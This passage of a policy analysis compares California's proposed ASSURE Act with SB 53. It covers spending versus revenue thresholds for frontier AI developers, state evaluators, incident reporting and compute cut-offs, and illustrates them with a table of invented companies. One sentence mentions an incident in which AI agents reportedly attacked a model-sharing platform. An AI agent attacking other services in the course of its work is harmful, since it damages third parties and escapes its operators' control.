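Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would replace the revenue test with a spending test. A frontier developer would be large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Large developers would have to accept evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

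The bill is stricter on smaller firms in one way and fairer to them in another. The table compares four invented companies, assuming all their AI spending counts as frontier research.

| Company | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with no revenue, spends $300m a year, model of 3 × 10²⁶ | lower tier | large |
| Lab with $100m revenue, spends $150m a year, model of 5 × 10²⁵ | not covered | large |
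| Software firm with $600m revenue, spends $80m a year, model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ | large | lower tier |
| Start-up with $2m revenue, spends $20m a year, model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ | not covered | lower tier |

In the first two rows, low sales no longer exempt a well-funded lab from the heavier duties. The result in the third row may be less desirable, because the software firm has a larger model than the second lab and can easily afford the work.

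The start-up is the hard case. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not limit the duty to assess catastrophic risk to large developers. If that work cost the $5 million a year assumed earlier for SB 53's heavier duties, it would take a quarter of the start-up's research budget. The bill could instead require a shorter test from a company of that size, and whether it does matters more than the exact threshold.

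Lowering the threshold would also roughly double the number of models forecast to be above it in 2028. But on the assumptions in the earlier table, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of better training methods, so the legislature would have to cut the threshold again by 2029 to keep covering models with the same abilities.

Bauer-Kahan also argues that the bill would help the state check on large labs. It is unclear whether this year's incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, met SB 53's test for a report to the government. As a result, much of what the public knows comes from what companies chose to disclose. State evaluators inside the large labs would reduce that dependence. They would be little help in checking the threshold, because the doubtful cases are companies that say they are below it, and those companies would have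 no evaluators.

A state report published on 18 November 2026 recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and release, according to a summary from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The threshold would then matter less, and a wrong count would do the public less harm, because a company wrongly placed below the threshold would still have to meet the baseline. But the baseline would also cover very small firms, so the case for sparing them from fixed costs would apply in full again.

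### Evidence that would help

Comparing developers' own computing totals with their suppliers' records would help show whether the present thresholds work. The comparison would have to include companies that filed nothing, because New York City's experience suggests that they account for most of the problem. If the totals usually agree to within a few per cent, self-reporting is good enough for everyone except labs very close to the threshold. If companies that filed nothing turn out to have trained models using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the state needs to check cloud records routinely.

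The other would come from extending the tests suggested earlier for exempt developers to new models above and below the compute threshold. Each year, evaluators would look for the smallest training run that produced a model able to give serious help with, say, a pathogen or a cyberattack. If that figure falls from 10²⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ is already too high, even if a lower one would cover many more models. If models trained with 10²⁶ operations still can't give such help and only much larger ones can, the legislature can raise the threshold and exempt the smaller developers.
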